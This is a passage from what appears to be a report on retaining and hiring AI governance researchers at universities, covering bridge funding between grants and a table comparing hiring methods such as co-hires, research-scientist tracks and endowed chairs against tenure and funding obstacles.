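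Bridge funding covers a researcher's salary for a few months between grants. It is probably the cheapest way to keep a good postdoc whose next grant is late. If a center employs postdocs for two years at a time and one in four needs six months of extra pay, it would need to set aside about 6% of its postdoc salary bill.

It may not have even that much to spare. Grant money usually has to be spent on the project it was awarded for, so a reserve normally comes from overhead, gifts or the university's own budget. Oxford's host department might receive about £19,000 a year in overhead from the Coefficient grant, which would pay one postdoc for roughly four months. Centers rarely publicize their reserves, so a candidate has to ask whether a center has one and who can use it.

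### Matching methods to obstacles

Tenure review is the hardest obstacle to remove, because co-hires, clusters and shared centers all leave tenure decisions with a department. Research-scientist tracks avoid tenure review but usually depend on soft money. A university could combine methods, for example by creating a tenure-track post through a co-hire and agreeing in writing beforehand how the department will treat policy reports.

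| Method | Obstacle it reduces | Obstacle it leaves | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-hires | A department's reluctance to pay for the whole post; grants running out | Disciplinary tenure standards | Bloom and colleagues praised Penn State's planning, but tenure and retention rates are unknown |
| Group hiring | Having no colleagues with related interests | Tenure standards; weak collaboration | Mixed in a survey of 199 professors, none hired specifically for AI governance |
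| Statewide center | Lack of compute | Lack of time; possibly few new posts | None yet; launched in November 2026 |
| Retraining social scientists | Lack of knowledge about AI | Limited technical depth | None yet; first group started in 2026 |
| Policy training for technical doctoral students | Lack of policy knowledge | No guaranteed job afterwards | Some strong early papers; Oxford's 2025 entrants have yet to finish |
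| Research-scientist track | Tenure review | Soft money | In use at MIT FutureTech; retention unknown |
| Professor of practice | Too few academic publications | No tenure | Unknown in this field |
| Endowed chair | Dependence on grant renewals | High cost; little help for junior researchers | In use at Maryland; effect on retention unknown |
| Bridge funding | Short gaps between grants | No long-term salary | Unknown in this field |
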